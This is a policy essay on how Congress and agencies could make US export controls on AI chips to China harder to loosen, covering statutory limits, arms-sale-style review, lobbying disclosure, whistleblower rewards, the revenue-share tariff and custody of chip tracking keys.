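BIS ended the presumption of denial for the H200 in January 2026 with a single rule that took effect the day it came out. Congress didn't vote on it, no other department could veto it, and the exemption from court review gave opponents almost no chance of stopping it. Several changes to the law would make such a reversal harder, either by requiring someone else to agree or by making officials explain their decision. They could also make a mistaken control harder to fix.

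### Limits written in statute

If Congress put the chip limits into law, BIS could no longer raise them, and a company that wanted to sell a faster chip to China would have to persuade Congress to pass a new law. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) lists precedents, including a law against exporting munitions to governments that sponsor terrorism.

That law lets the president waive the ban for national security reasons, and waivers can leave a ban with little effect. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned the export of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, unless the president found that a launch was in the national interest. Presidents Bush and Clinton repeatedly waived the ban, including for Loral's satellite, which Clinton approved in February 1998. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no waiver for the most powerful chips.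 Khawam finds this defensible, since it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require rushing them to China, Russia or Iran.

A president can also decline to enforce a ban. A 2024 law prohibited American app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for about a year while he arranged a deal. Nvidia would take a risk by relying on a promise like that, because the government generally has five years to bring an export case, and a later administration might bring one.

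When officials stop enforcing one rule, they can weaken another. Huawei once used a shell company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC, so in January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that such chips needed a license. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a July 2026 letter that this presumption only worked because the AI Diffusion Rule required licenses for those chips worldwide. Once BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, TSMC could again supply unvetted buyers in third countries.

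A fixed limit also goes out of date as chips improve. Under the U.S. Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, BIS could change the limits after about two years with a majority vote of the Operating Committee. If Commerce, State, Defense and Energy each had a vote, any three could raise the limits, and the president appoints the heads of all four. BIS would also have to find that the change would not harm national security, but it would be judging its own proposal.

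An automatic formula would leave officials less to decide. For example, Congress could set

limit = ¼ × TPP of the fastest chip on general sale in the United States

With Nvidia's B200 as the fastest chip, the limit would be 9,000, and it would rise to 18,000 if the next generation were twice as fast. But Nvidia could also raise the limit without improving its silicon. The B200 is two large pieces of silicon in one package, sold as a single chip, and putting four such pieces in a package would double the limit. A formula based on performance density would be harder to manipulate this way. Either formula would let China have faster chips every few years, even if the military risk hadn't fallen.

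### Arms-sale review and *INS v. Chadha*

The AI OVERWATCH Act's review of licenses for less powerful chips comes from the Arms Export Control Act. Under that law, the president must notify Congress 30 days before most large arms sales, or 15 days before sales to NATO members and a few other allies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). Congress can then block the sale with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

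Congress used to have a stronger power on paper. From 1974 it could block a sale with a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the president. The Supreme Court made such resolutions unusable in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). That case concerned a federal law that allowed either house of Congress to overrule an immigration judge's decision to let someone remain in the United States. The House of Representatives had used it against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa.

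The Court held that the House's vote was legislation because it changed Chadha's legal rights. Under the Constitution, legislation has to pass both houses and go to the president to sign or veto. A vote by one house meets neither requirement. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but doesn't go to the president, so it can't block an arms sale either. In 1986 Congress changed the arms law to require a joint resolution.

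The same reasoning applies to chip licenses. Once Congress has given Commerce the power to issue them, Congress can stop a particular license only by passing another law. A president who wants the sale will veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A chip company with the president on its side therefore needs only 34 senators to block the override.

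Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 298 resolutions of disapproval between 1974 and December 2024. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 against selling radar planes and other equipment to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate rejected the resolution by 52 to 48. It would have passed if three senators had switched sides. Today opponents would need 19 more Senate votes than they got in 1981. In 1985 Congress enacted a joint resolution about arms for Jordan, but it only led President Reagan to postpone the sale.

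Presidents can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. The first Trump administration did this in May 2019 for 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress passed three resolutions against some of the transfers, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The Biden administration later used the same power for transfers to Ukraine and Israel.

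Congress has had more influence before the formal notice. The State Department usually tells the relevant committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before that notice, and generally won't go ahead if a senior member places a "hold" on it. The Congressional Research Service believes opposition at this stage has changed the timing and content of some sales, and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others.

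But holds are a custom, and an administration can ignore them. Khawam notes that the Trump administration did so in February 2025 with $8 billion of arms for Israel. He doubts that the custom would develop for chips, because the bill's purpose is to restrain an administration that disagrees with it. Congress couldn't easily make holds binding, since a committee that could block a license by itself would again conflict with *Chadha*.

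The AI OVERWATCH Act has gone through several versions of this review. Brian Mast's original House bill borrowed the Senate's fast-track rules for arms sales, under which a committee has ten days to act and opponents can't delay a vote indefinitely. His June 2026 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the blocking resolution but dropped those rules. The April Senate bill required only notice. The fast track matters more than explicit permission to pass a resolution. Congress can always pass a law, but without a fast track its leaders can decline to schedule a vote.

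Congress could require a joint resolution of approval, so that a license would fail unless both houses voted for it and the president signed. Giroti (2026) proposes this for arms sales in *Made in the U.S.A*. A 2025 bill by Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi would require it for each shipment of advanced AI chips to China, with narrow exceptions, according to congress.wiki. Such a requirement would satisfy *Chadha*, but BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year under the January 2026 rule, and Congress lacks the time and technical staff to judge them one by one, so the requirement would probably work as a ban.

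Any of these reviews would also move more of the lobbying to Congress. Khawam reports that shortly before Mast's committee voted in January 2026, around a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days. They used similar phrases, and two made the same typo. Nobody has established who organized the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it.

### One license under three procedures

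Suppose a company releases a data center chip in 2027 with a TPP of 12,000 and memory bandwidth of 5,000 gigabytes per second. It sells 400,000 of them in the United States and then applies to export 100,000 to a Chinese cloud company.

Under today's rules, the chip is below both limits for case-by-case review, and the order is within the volume cap of 200,000. If the Defense Department objects, Commerce can still approve the license, and the last appeal goes to the president, so a company that has already persuaded him will win. The public may never hear about the disagreement.

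Under the Senate bill, BIS would have to refuse because the chip went on sale after January 1, 2026, and has a TPP above 4,800. The company could ask Congress for an amendment or wait until BIS was allowed to change the limits.

Now suppose Congress had chosen arms-sale review for this chip instead of a ban. Commerce sends two committees the application on March 1, with the quantity, the buyer and the conditions, and can issue the license on March 31. Under Mast's June text, a blocking resolution would have to become law before then. Even with a fast track, a Senate committee could take ten days, and the president could wait ten days, not counting Sundays, before vetoing the resolution. That would leave

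30 − 10 − 11 = 9 days

for both houses to pass the resolution and then override the veto. In 2019, 66 days passed between the administration's announcement of the Gulf arms sales and the Senate's failed override. Congress could still pass an ordinary law after the deadline, but the company might already have delivered the chips.

| Procedure | What the company needs | What opponents need | What the public learns |
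|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rules | Commerce's approval, or the president's if another department keeps appealing | A department that will appeal, and a president who agrees with it | Usually nothing |
| Statutory ban | A new law, or higher limits after about two years | Only that officials enforce the ban | Votes on any bill to change it |
| Arms-sale review | The administration and 34 senators | Two-thirds of both houses within 30 days | The buyer and quantity, if a member of Congress introduces a resolution |

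The company's best strategy under today's rules is to persuade the president. Arms-sale review hardly changes that, though it makes his decision more embarrassing if the buyer is unpopular.

### Presumptions and published criteria

Congress could also put the presumption of denial into law, publish the criteria for exceptions, and require officials to explain in writing how each license met them. This would make it harder for officials to grant a license as a favor and would give inspectors a written record to check.

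This works only if the criteria are specific. The Senate bill would have officials certify that the United States will keep its lead over China in installed computing power, which outsiders can test with estimates like Epoch AI's. Officials would also certify that the license won't harm national security, a claim so vague that almost any official could sign it.

Officials would also have to certify that the government has "no information indicating" that the buyer has supported or will support China's military, directly or indirectly. An official probably could not honestly certify this for Tencent or Alibaba while both are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, so the requirement could rule out some of the largest approved buyers.

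A dishonest certification would be hard to challenge, because the bill would become part of the 2018 export control law and share its exemption from most court review. The 1997 law on fast computers also required written reasons, and the limits rose anyway. Congress could let courts review chip licenses, but Nvidia could then sue over refusals, and such suits are a large part of what the exemption prevents.

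Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Khawam quotes, argues that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be permissive, enforceable and safe at the same time. He would ban all such sales.

### Which departments should decide?

Congress could let the Defense or State Department veto a chip license. BIS already needs a unanimous vote to take a company off the Entity List. The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler told his staff to approve H200 sales over other departments' objections, which the same rule for licenses would have prevented.

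Unanimity would also block some licenses for safe sales. To use invented numbers, suppose four departments vote independently, and each has a 50% chance of approving a dangerous sale and a 90% chance of approving a safe one. Requiring all four to approve would block about 94% of dangerous sales and 34% of safe ones.

| Votes needed | Chance that a dangerous sale goes ahead | Chance that a safe sale goes ahead |
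|---|---|---|
| Three of four | 31% | 95% |
| All four | 6% | 66% |

Unanimity would stop most of the dangerous sales that get through a majority vote, but it would also stop about a third of the safe ones. The table also assumes the departments are independent, and they aren't, because the president can dismiss any secretary. A Defense veto would protect against a Commerce Department that was too close to Nvidia, but much less against a president Nvidia had already persuaded.

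Congress could also move chip licensing out of the Commerce Department, whose other duties include helping American companies sell abroad. It moved satellite licensing to the State Department in 1999, and State then treated even ordinary components as munitions. But State also has its own reasons to approve chip sales, since American diplomats can offer other governments access to chips. The Defense Department has less reason to promote exports but would probably give little weight to their benefits. Nvidia would have to build new relationships in either department, but it has the money to do so.

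### Public logs of contacts and licenses

Other agencies already publish their contacts with companies. Anyone who lobbies the Federal Communications Commission about a pending rule usually has to file a summary of their arguments within two business days. If BIS had a similar rule, the public could see whether Nvidia had asked for a particular limit on memory bandwidth before BIS adopted it. Today's lobbying reports don't show this because they list only the topic.

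BIS would have to leave trade secrets and classified information out of the log, and companies would try to put as much as possible in those categories. The log would also need to cover technical staff, trade associations and the commerce secretary. But a log at BIS would not record a chief executive's meeting in the Oval Office, where the most important conversations about the H20 seem to have taken place.

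License applications are confidential, but the 2018 law entitles the chair and the senior minority member of each relevant committee to see them. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked this right in her July 2026 letter. The right is unusually strong for a minority party, but it depends on a member asking and the department cooperating. Congress could instead require BIS to publish the number of chips it approves each quarter, by country and buyer.

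Companies would object that this reveals their customers to competitors. Mast's June text offers a reasonable compromise. It would let a blocking resolution name the buyer and describe the chips and their quantity, but not disclose other licensing information, such as the price.

### Officials' finances and later jobs

The main federal conflict-of-interest statute makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances. It also counts the finances of their spouses, minor children and business partners, but not their adult children. Howard Lutnick could therefore transfer his stake in Cantor Fitzgerald to his family and still work on rules that affected Cantor's clients. A separate ethics regulation covers close relatives, but a department can permit an official to take part anyway. Congress could extend the statute to adult children and require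 departments to publish every waiver.

The conflict-of-interest statute exempts the president and vice president. Other officials with a conflict can leave a decision to a colleague, but nobody else has the president's powers, so a rule that made him step aside might be unconstitutional. A law against owning shares in individual companies would avoid most of this problem, because he could keep making every decision. Such a law would not have affected Nvidia's $25 million pledge to Trump's ballroom.

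The rules on later employment are also narrow. Former officials can never lobby the government over a license they personally handled, and senior officials can't lobby their old department about anything for at least a year. But the permanent ban doesn't cover general rules, so a senior official who wrote a chip limit can lobby against it once that period ends.

Congress could lengthen the ban on former BIS officials, but BIS would then find it harder to hire chip engineers because it would limit their later careers. The gain might also be small, since Nvidia's known lobbyists came mostly from Congress and the chip industry, and a longer ban wouldn't have stopped Nvidia from hiring them.

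### Money and engineers for BIS

BIS could check a company's claims about the effects of a proposed limit if it had more engineers of its own. Those engineers would need job protection and a right to put their advice on record, or political appointees could ignore the advice and there would be no record of it.

The 25% tariff on H200s would be a bad way to fund BIS. It could bring in more than BIS's whole budget, but if BIS kept that money, its funding would depend on approving sales to China.

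A fixed fee for each application would avoid this, because a company would pay it whether or not it got the license. At $100,000 each, 100 applications would raise $10 million, enough to pay about 50 engineers $200,000 each. Congress would have to lift its ban on license fees. BIS would also have to keep the fee close to the cost of the review, because a higher fee might count as an unconstitutional tax on exports.

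Fees can also give an industry influence over its regulator. Drug companies have helped pay for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency has negotiated its performance goals with the companies. BIS would be more independent if Congress set the fee permanently and gave companies no say in how fast the bureau works.

### When the rule is wrong

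Khawam argues that a statutory ban reflects how a threat looked when the law passed and then survives through inertia, whereas arms-sale review has lasted 50 years because it sets out a process instead of an outcome. He makes a strong case for applying review even to the most powerful chips, without an emergency waiver. But review depends on an administration that treats objections from Congress as legitimate, and he concedes that the bill's drafters probably couldn't count on one.

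Congress may also write a mistaken belief into law. The Senate bill would require officials to certify that a sale to China won't reduce the supply of chips for Americans. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing for CSIS, argues that selling H200s to China doesn't reduce the supply of Nvidia's newest chips, because those use different manufacturing processes and packaging. If he is right, officials would have to keep ruling out a problem that doesn't exist until Congress changed the law. He may be only partly right, since the same few companies make the memory for the H200 and the newest chips.

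Fixed limits also restrict what a president can offer in negotiations. Trump could not have suspended the affiliates rule as part of the 2025 truce with China if it had been a statute without a waiver. A future president might want to offer advanced chips in return for something more valuable, such as inspections of Chinese data centers.

But a president with less to offer also faces fewer demands. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain by limiting their own options, because the other side then stops asking for what they can't give. If only Congress could release the most powerful chips, Beijing would have less reason to restrict rare earths in the hope of getting them, and Nvidia would have less reason to court the president. The drawback is greatest if a very good deal comes along, but Congress could still pass a law to approve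 it.

### Whom does an expiry date favor?

An expiry date seems to answer these objections, because Congress has to reconsider the rule. But it also changes who benefits when Congress does nothing. Suppose any bill has to get through five stages, such as committees, floor votes and the president's signature, with a 70% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%

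An expiry date on a chip ban clearly favors Nvidia, because the ban's supporters then have to pass a bill to renew it. If the ban has no expiry date, Nvidia needs a bill to repeal it. Suppose, for illustration, that either bill has a 17% chance of passing. The ban would then have an 83% chance of surviving a repeal attempt, but only a 17% chance of being renewed. Supporters could improve their odds by attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill.

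Congress has a poor record of renewing export laws on time. The main export control statute expired in 2001, and Congress didn't pass a permanent replacement until 2018. In the meantime, presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. A president who wanted the chips sold would not use those powers to extend a chip ban that had expired.

The AI OVERWATCH Act's 18-month ban is much weaker than a permanent one, because Nvidia would only have to prevent a renewal and then persuade Trump.

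Scheduled reviews would serve the same purpose without this drawback, because the limits would have no expiry date. Every two years, officials would have to publish answers to specific questions, such as whether Chinese companies could make comparable chips in large numbers. Congress would then have to vote on any changes the officials proposed.

Congress already has a model for handling changes that powerful interests will fight over. In 1990 it set up a procedure for closing military bases, which members nearly always defend in their own districts. An independent commission drew up a list, the president had to accept or reject it as a whole, and it took effect unless Congress passed a joint resolution against it. Congress didn't reject any of the four lists that followed, the last in 2005.

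A similar commission could propose a complete set of chip limits every two years, so that a company couldn't get one limit changed through a private meeting. Companies would still lobby over who sat on the commission and would supply much of its data, so it would need its own engineers.

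## Can the firm's incentives, or the dependence on it, be changed?

Stricter procedures would make it harder for Nvidia to get looser export rules, but they would not reduce what the company gains if it succeeds. Some proposals would reduce that gain. Others would make the government less dependent on one seller or give someone else a reason to defend the controls.

### Would more competition weaken the lobbying?

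Suppose lifting a rule is worth a total of $10 billion to chip suppliers. A sole supplier would gain all of it, while each of five equal suppliers would gain $2 billion, even if it left the lobbying to the other four.

Two billion dollars is still worth lobbying for, so the effect depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose, for illustration, that

extra chance of success (percentage points) = 0.1 × √(total spending in millions of dollars)

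so that a budget four times as large only doubles the effect. A sole supplier would do best to spend $25 million. With five suppliers acting separately, the lobbying would stop at $1 million in total, because beyond that point another dollar would bring the firm that spent it less than a dollar.

| | Total lobbying | Extra chance of success | Average gain per firm, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
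| Sole supplier | $25 million | 0.5 points | $25 million |
| Five suppliers acting separately | $1 million | 0.1 points | $1.8 million |
| Five suppliers sharing the cost | $25 million | 0.5 points | $5 million |

Competition cuts the lobbying by 96% in this example, but all five firms do better if they share the cost. Chipmakers can already do that through their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association. In March 2026 it opposed the Chip Security Act and called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him of chip tracking, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing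 in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the association publicly raised a doubt that its most important member didn't share.

More sellers also mean more work for the government, since a smuggler needs only one careless seller. If each of five has a 10% chance of screening its buyers badly in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

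The five sellers would also compete for the same customers, so a strict one could lose business to a lax one. Competition would therefore weaken the lobbying but make the rules harder to enforce.

### Which way is the market moving?

AMD is growing fast but isn't catching up with Nvidia. Its data center revenue, which includes sales of ordinary server processors, rose 97% in a year to $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Nvidia's data center revenue was nearly 13 times as large in its latest quarter, and its total revenue had grown by 103%. In August, *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) suggested that AMD might not be taking any of Nvidia's share of AI systems. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*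 gave a more optimistic view of Nvidia's rivals in November, but it predicted that Jensen Huang's departure would help them, and he was back within two weeks.

The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are a bigger challenge. Epoch AI found that Google had more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its own TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. In that forecast, shipments of custom chips grow by 44.6% this year and those of general-purpose AI chips like Nvidia's by 16.1%. If both rates continued, custom chips would overtake general-purpose ones in a little over four years. But Nvidia's share of the world's compute may fall more slowly than its share of shipments, because each new server does more. Each also costs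 more, and Nvidia's revenue has grown much faster than 16% as a result.

For now, this growth won't divide the $10 billion among more firms. Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves or rent them out through their clouds, so Nvidia and AMD would still get nearly all the profit from looser chip exports. That could change if Google's chips go on general sale. Epoch AI (2026) noted that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

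Custom chips may have more effect by making Nvidia's customers less afraid to oppose it. Amazon has been trying to depend less on Nvidia. After Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023, an Amazon executive wrote privately that Anthropic had won the deal by agreeing to use Amazon's chips, according to Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia’s AI Chip Supremacy*.

If custom chips spread, Washington would depend less on Nvidia and more on the hyperscalers, which already own most of the world's AI compute and have their own reasons to want looser rules. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) reports that ByteDance runs AI models on Amazon's cloud and trains them on Oracle's. The most important lobbying may therefore shift from chip exports to cloud rentals. The foundry market would stay just as concentrated, because TSMC makes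 nearly all the custom chips too.

### Controls at several points

A government can reduce its dependence on Nvidia without waiting for the market, by also placing controls on foundries, memory makers, server makers and cloud companies. Suppose Nvidia's checks miss 20% of forbidden buyers and a server maker's checks miss 30% of those that remain. Then

0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

of forbidden buyers get through. But this works only if the server maker does its own checking. If it assumes that a buyer Nvidia approved must be safe, the second check adds nothing.

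In practice, several controls have leaked at about the same time. Huawei secretly ordered enough silicon from TSMC for more than a million of its best AI chips, according to *Issue Brief*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. IAPS adds that Huawei and others may have obtained high-bandwidth memory illegally, and that Chinese foundries probably used imported tools to make advanced chips despite a ban. These leaks are also an argument for having several controls. Huawei's AI chips need the memory as well as the silicon, so a firm control on memory would have made the silicon much less useful.

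No company in the supply chain caught the leak at TSMC. TechInsights, an independent firm, discovered it by taking apart a Huawei chip and recognizing TSMC's work (Grunewald 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*). By the time TSMC reported the violation, it had shipped millions of chips.

Controls at several points also offer little protection if the same official can loosen all of them. Once the president approves an H200 sale, the server maker has no reason to refuse it. The controls would protect more if different governments held them. If Taiwan, as TSMC's home, and South Korea, as the main source of high-bandwidth memory, also had to approve sales to China, Nvidia would have to win over three governments. But each government has its own exporters to protect, and the dispute over ASML's machines shows how hard it is to get allies to agree. Controls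 at several points would also give BIS more companies to supervise with the same small staff, and each company would lobby over its own part of the rules.

### Giving other companies a stake

Export licenses for Nvidia hurt other companies, which could make those companies useful defenders of the controls. Dong, whose organization supports legal action on AI safety, lists rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, and AI developers that compete with Chinese ones. American buyers may also wait longer or pay more for chips. Dong argues that all of these groups could sue over the government's 25% share of H200 sales, even if Nvidia never does.

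A company can sue only if winning would help it. To show that it would, Dong relies on Trump's remarks, which suggest he would not have granted the licenses without the payments. But if a court struck down the tariff and Trump left the licenses in place, Nvidia's rivals would face the same competition as before, and Nvidia would make more on each sale. Dong suggests that states such as California could also sue, because the payments reduce the profits they tax. A victory for California, too, would remove the payment and leave the sales alone. Many of the other possible plaintiffs buy chips from Nvidia and might not want to take it to court.

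Companies that check compliance gain from the rules more directly. The American laboratories that test H200s before export will presumably defend the testing requirement. But they would lose business under an export ban, because they earn money only when chips ship. The exporter is also their customer, and a laboratory that fails too many shipments could lose that customer to a more lenient laboratory.

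Economists led by Esther Duflo studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid those auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. BIS could assign laboratories to exporters in the same way.

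### Liability and rewards for whistleblowers

At Nvidia's usual margin, a fine of twice the value of a sale discourages a doubtful sale only if the chance of paying it is above 37.5%. If the chance were 10%, the fine would have to be

0.75 / 0.10 = 7.5

times the value of the sale. Congress could raise the maximum that far, or it could make violators more likely to pay.

Grunewald writes that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew about a violation. Congress could remove the need for that evidence by making sellers liable whenever their chips reach a forbidden user, unless they had carried out specified checks, such as visiting the buyer's data center. Sellers could then no longer protect themselves by asking few questions. But they might refuse honest small buyers in countries such as Malaysia because the checks would cost too much, and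 Nvidia would lobby over which checks to require.

The government could also pay people who report violations. The Senate has unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act (Office of Senator Mike Rounds, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*). A House committee approved a companion bill in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025), but the full House had apparently not voted on either bill by early December. Under the text put to the Senate in May (reproduced by Congress.wiki, 2026), a whistleblower would receive 10% to 30% of the fine that BIS collected. If BIS collected the maximum fine of $200 million on a $100 million shipment, the reward would be $20 million to $60 million. Foreigners would qualify, which matters because most diversion happens abroad, and an employee whose company retaliated could sue for reinstatement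 and double back pay.

The model is a whistleblower program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. Three insiders who reported that the brokerage Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money shared $83 million, 20% of the firm's $415 million settlement. Grunewald notes that the limited research on the program's effects suggests it has reduced fraud in financial reports. There is also some evidence that insiders in the chip trade will report wrongdoing. In early 2025, an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people over $390 million of AI servers, according to IAPS.

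The bill would work less well against small foreign resellers, as Grunewald concedes. The reward depends on what BIS collects, so if a reseller diverted $100 million of chips but had only $2 million to pay a fine, the whistleblower would get at most $600,000. The bill would work better against large server makers and foundries with business in the United States. Compliance staff at these companies probably know the most, but they would qualify for a reward only in certain cases, such as when 120 days had passed since they raised the problem internally.

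A more serious weakness is that the Commerce Department would be in charge. The secretary would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and "may" pay a reward but need not. This offers little to someone who suspects a company has allies in the department, as critics say Nvidia had in the Megaspeed case. Grunewald mentions an alternative, modeled on the False Claims Act, in which whistleblowers sue violators themselves and keep part of the penalty. About 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered under that law in 2022 came from such cases. But a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that these suits are unconstitutional, and the case went to appeal.

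IAPS and Grunewald both expect the whistleblower program to pay for itself, and argue that the penalties BIS already collects would cover its startup costs. IAPS puts the median of those penalties since 2011 at $29 million a year. But under the Senate text, only fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower go into the program's fund, so the fund would start empty and BIS would have to pay the first costs from its own budget.

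### Replacing the lost sales

The government could also compensate Nvidia. In its best quarter for licensed sales to China, the company probably kept about $1.2 billion after the tariff and production costs. To match this at a 75% margin, the government would have to buy

$1.2 billion / 0.75 = $1.6 billion

of extra chips each quarter, or $6.4 billion a year. That is about 27 times BIS's budget. Universities could use the chips, but they would be an expensive way to protect an export rule. The cost would also rise with the size of the lost market. Nvidia had expected to sell about $7.1 billion of H20s in a single quarter before the April 2025 restriction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

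While chips are scarce, government purchases of Nvidia's chips would mostly take them from other customers and pay Nvidia for sales it hadn't lost. A promise to buy only if orders fell below a set level would cost much less, and would help when Nvidia most wanted the Chinese market back. The government couldn't stop Nvidia from taking the money and lobbying anyway, because the Constitution protects the right to petition. But it could end the purchases if the export rule were loosened, so Nvidia would lose that income if its lobbying succeeded.

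Making exports to allies easier would take far less public money. Huang told senators in December 2026 that America is best served "when the world’s AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and quicker licenses for allied countries would help achieve that. The government could withdraw faster licensing from a company that sold carelessly. Chips could still be diverted, since Nvidia generally needed no license for its sales to Megaspeed in Singapore, so faster licenses would have to come with better checks on who uses the chips.

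### Why a share of the revenue works the other way

Taking a share of export revenue changes the government's incentives as well as the company's. Suppose officials believe that a $1 billion chip sale would do the country $100 million more harm than good. They should refuse it. But if the government takes 25% of the revenue, the Treasury gets $250 million, and an official who counts that as a benefit will approve the sale. That money would come mostly from Nvidia's shareholders, so the country as a whole wouldn't be $250 million better off, and the sale would still do more harm than good.

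Members of both parties objected when Trump announced the H20 deal. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses", as Quartz reported. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said it would signal that American security principles are "negotiable for the right fee", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Gresser (2025), in *‘Export control’ decisions ought to be made on ‘national security’ grounds*, points out that the same incentive could lead officials to hold up a harmless export until the company agreed to pay.

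Thomas Howell, writing for CSIS, notes that the 25% tariff gives Nvidia a reason to favor American buyers. At the company's usual margin of 75%, the tariff takes a third of what it gains from a looser rule. That should slightly weaken its lobbying, but the tariff also gives the government a financial interest in the same sales.

The payments hardly matter to the federal budget, but they are large compared with the cost of enforcement. A 15% share of the H20 sales that Nvidia had expected in one quarter would have been $1.1 billion, nearly five times BIS's annual budget. Whistleblower rewards create a safer incentive. Under the Senate bill, BIS could spend leftover fines on enforcement. IAPS warns that this might tempt BIS to pursue unjust penalties, but it would at least give BIS a reason to look for violations, whereas a revenue share rewards the government for approving sales.

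### Who should hold the keys?

Whoever runs location checks will learn where many of the world's AI chips are. Nvidia already runs such checks for customers who use its software, but it has an interest in not finding diverted chips. If BIS ran them, foreign customers might fear remote access or a kill switch. Security Boulevard (2025) reports that Chinese commentators had these fears about the H20. An independent body with published specifications could be easier for both sides to trust. Had one existed, its engineers could have told Congress whether tracking was feasible.

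The danger depends on which cryptographic keys the body holds. Each chip contains a secret key, and the manufacturer has a separate key it uses to certify that chips are genuine. A smuggler with a copy of the manufacturer's key could make an ordinary computer in Malaysia respond in place of a chip that was in China. The manufacturer uses another key to approve firmware changes, and anyone who held it could alter what the chips do or shut them down.

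The independent body needs only the public keys, which can't be used to imitate a chip, control it or switch it off. It could still abuse its position by leaking a map of the world's data centers, which would interest thieves and hostile armies, or by falsely reporting that a country's chips were missing.

Washington could still order Nvidia to use the firmware key as a kill switch. To make that harder, Nvidia could split the key among five holders in different countries and require three of them to approve any change. If each holder had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt or coerced, the chance that at least three were would be about 0.9%. Similarly, at least three of seven trusted volunteers must take part before anyone can use the master key of the internet's domain name system. But splitting Nvidia's key would slow urgent security repairs, and neither Nvidia nor Washington has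 an obvious reason to give up control.

Published specifications would let outside experts look for flaws in the design, but wouldn't prove that a particular chip follows it. The body would have to buy chips at random and take some apart, as TechInsights did with Huawei's. It would also need money that didn't depend on exports. Congress can't tax exports, but it could charge a fee on AI chips sold in the United States. A 0.1% fee on $200 billion in sales would raise $200 million a year. Nvidia would still know more about its chips than the inspectors did, and many of the engineers qualified to inspect them would have worked there.
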